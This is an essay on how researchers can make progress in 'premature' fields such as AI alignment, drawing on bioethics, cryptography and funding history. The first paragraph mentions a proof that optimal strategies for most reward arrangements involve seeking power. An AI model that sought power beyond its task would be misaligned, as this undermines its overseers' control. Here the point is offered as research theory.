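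Another method is to prove something about most members of a large class. The simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve planning problems, can take an extremely long time in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by adding a little random noise to the inputs. The worst inputs are so rare that a small change nearly always turns them into easy ones. Shimi saw a similar pattern in work by Alex Turner and colleagues, who proved that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most arrangements of rewards involves seeking power. They didn't need an AI system to prove this. But because developers don't choose goals at random, somebody still has to study real training to find out which goals an AI is likely to get.

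Theorists can also rule out whole types of argument. For example, computer scientists don't know whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, but they have proved that three families of techniques can't settle the question alone. They can therefore quickly reject a proposed proof that uses only those techniques. Shimi thought Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, was useful in the same way. It rules out the argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI will want what people want because it understands them.

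Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. They can then prove that a method is secure without knowing who will attack it, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. Adam Shimi (2022), in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, points out that nobody has a comparable limit for advanced AI, apart from the laws of physics. He thinks researchers therefore have to find a solution that works without a limit, find a realistic limit, or impose one. If they assume a limit only to make the proof work, they have solved a different problem.

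None of these four methods requires access to the object being studied. Shimi also mentions geologists and archaeologists, who study events they can't observe, but they can examine the physical remains of those events, and no such evidence exists for a future AI. Engineers' usual method, trying something and fixing what breaks, depends most on having the object. Apollo engineers repeatedly tested parts of the Moon rocket because things kept failing. Shimi doubts that people could safely do this with an AI that might cause a catastrophe on the first attempt, so he rejects waiting for the object. If early failures turn out to be small and recoverable, his argument for starting now is much weaker.

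Borrowed methods can also mislead. In *No one size fit all epistemic strategy*, Shimi gives the example of physicists, who guess that the function behind their data will be simple and well behaved and are usually right. He thinks the same guess about advanced machine learning or social processes would often be wrong. Methods that don't need an existing object to study are better at showing what would fail than at producing something that works, but they can still give researchers in a mostly premature area a few workable questions.

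### How bioethicists filled a gap

The history of bioethics shows how much the first people in a field can influence it. For decades Americans treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. But according to the historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its principles privately from 1903 until the 1970s. In the 1960s heart transplants and kidney dialysis raised new questions about who should receive treatment. There were also scandals, such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors saw ethical analysis as a distraction from practising medicine.

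Theologians and philosophers took up the questions instead, and some began to work on them full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s.

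When government commissions and courts wanted advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were already the established experts. Early staff of the Kennedy Institute wrote the *Belmont Report*, on the ethics of research with human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so publishers had no reason to produce a textbook. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course, and teachers used the bioethicists' book. Generations of medical students learned to discuss ethics using its four principles: autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm.

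Medical ethics was neglected rather than premature. The patients, treatments and scandals already existed, and people could ask whether researchers had deceived someone without any new instrument. The history therefore supports the claim that when officials suddenly need experts, they turn to people who have already been working on the subject, but not the broader claim that people can make progress on questions that nobody can answer yet.

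Even this depended on American doctors' absence from medical ethics. British and Dutch doctors faced the same new treatments, but by Baker's account their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and aspiring bioethicists there had much less influence. Muehlhauser also thinks the American funders were lucky. He based his account on only a few of the published histories.

The founders of a premature area could fill a similar gap with a framework that nobody can test, whereas bioethicists could at least try their principles on real patients' cases from the start.

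### What it costs to start too early

Founders can make enemies of the experts they will later need. This happened to cryonicists and to Drexler, and MIRI made some AI researchers more dismissive of alignment. Muehlhauser adds that some chemists and cryobiologists wrongly suspected that publicity had brought the newcomers a lot of money. Being early wasn't the only cause, since Seeman started work on DNA structures at about the same time as Drexler and seems to have made no such enemies.

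A fixed vocabulary is harder to avoid, because people need shared terms to work together. Early Friendly AI theorists described an AI's goals as a utility function, and many of the problems they studied made sense only for a system that had one. Newcomers who learn a field through such terms may take years to notice that the terms don't fit.

Funders can sometimes correct an early mistake. The first conservative public-interest law firms in the United States were organised by region and relied on local businesses, which abandoned their principles whenever profits were at stake. Michael Horowitz criticised this arrangement in a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation. By the 1990s, Muehlhauser reports, conservative foundations had moved their money to groups that followed his advice. The foundations were few and could act together. Laws are harder to undo, and early laws and rulings on bioethics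 still have a disproportionate effect, although bioethicists' own views have become more varied.

Founders also lose credibility when their predictions fail. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding for it shrank. AI research recovered, but a field of five people might not recover from a similar setback.

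A founder can lose credibility this way even if her forecast is good. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of such AI by then. If he told people "2028" and his probabilities were exactly right, there would still be a 73% chance that the year would pass without it. Ord expects some of this loss of credibility in 2027, because many people heard of the scenario as a firm prediction. Founders can reduce the risk by giving a range of dates, though a range attracts less attention and probably less money.

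### Work that suits a premature area

In a premature area, the useful work that takes the least effort is to state the problem precisely, including what would count as an answer and what is missing. Someone in another field who has the missing tool can then see that it applies. A precise statement may also show that part of the problem can already be worked on.

Tools are worth developing if they would be useful under several forecasts. Ord makes a similar point about money, skills and political influence, which people can redirect when they learn more. A useful tool may also come from an unexpected field. In the 1950s the geochemist Clair Patterson built an exceptionally clean laboratory because stray lead was spoiling his attempts to date the Earth using meteorites. In 1965 he used what he had learned to argue that people had far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Critics of leaded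 petrol in 1925 had no method sensitive enough to show this, and they would have had little reason to fund research on the age of meteorites.

It therefore makes sense to keep a few people informed about the area and neighbouring areas. Suppose paying someone to follow developments part-time costs $50,000 a year, and the missing input has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The average wait is 20 years, so the average cost is $1 million. That is worthwhile if noticing promptly would save more than that.

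A small group can keep ideas alive for that long. In 1938, 26 scholars met to discuss how to revive economic liberalism, and Friedrich Hayek later persuaded many supporters to cultivate academics and writers instead of seeking quick political victories. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the dominant economic policies in the 1970s, their alternative was ready. But Muehlhauser thinks they may have succeeded mainly because their ideas benefited big business and wealthy people, who could pay to spread them. Most premature research areas have no such supporters. People in a premature area are also still waiting for answers, whereas Hayek's group already had answers to spread.

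As with a pilot, a funder should write down in advance what would justify expanding or ending the work. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in 2016, it said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. It didn't specify what would count as a stronger case, and it went on to make much larger grants. A more specific condition would have been easier to check, such as two outside groups having used MIRI's results to predict how a trained AI system would behave.
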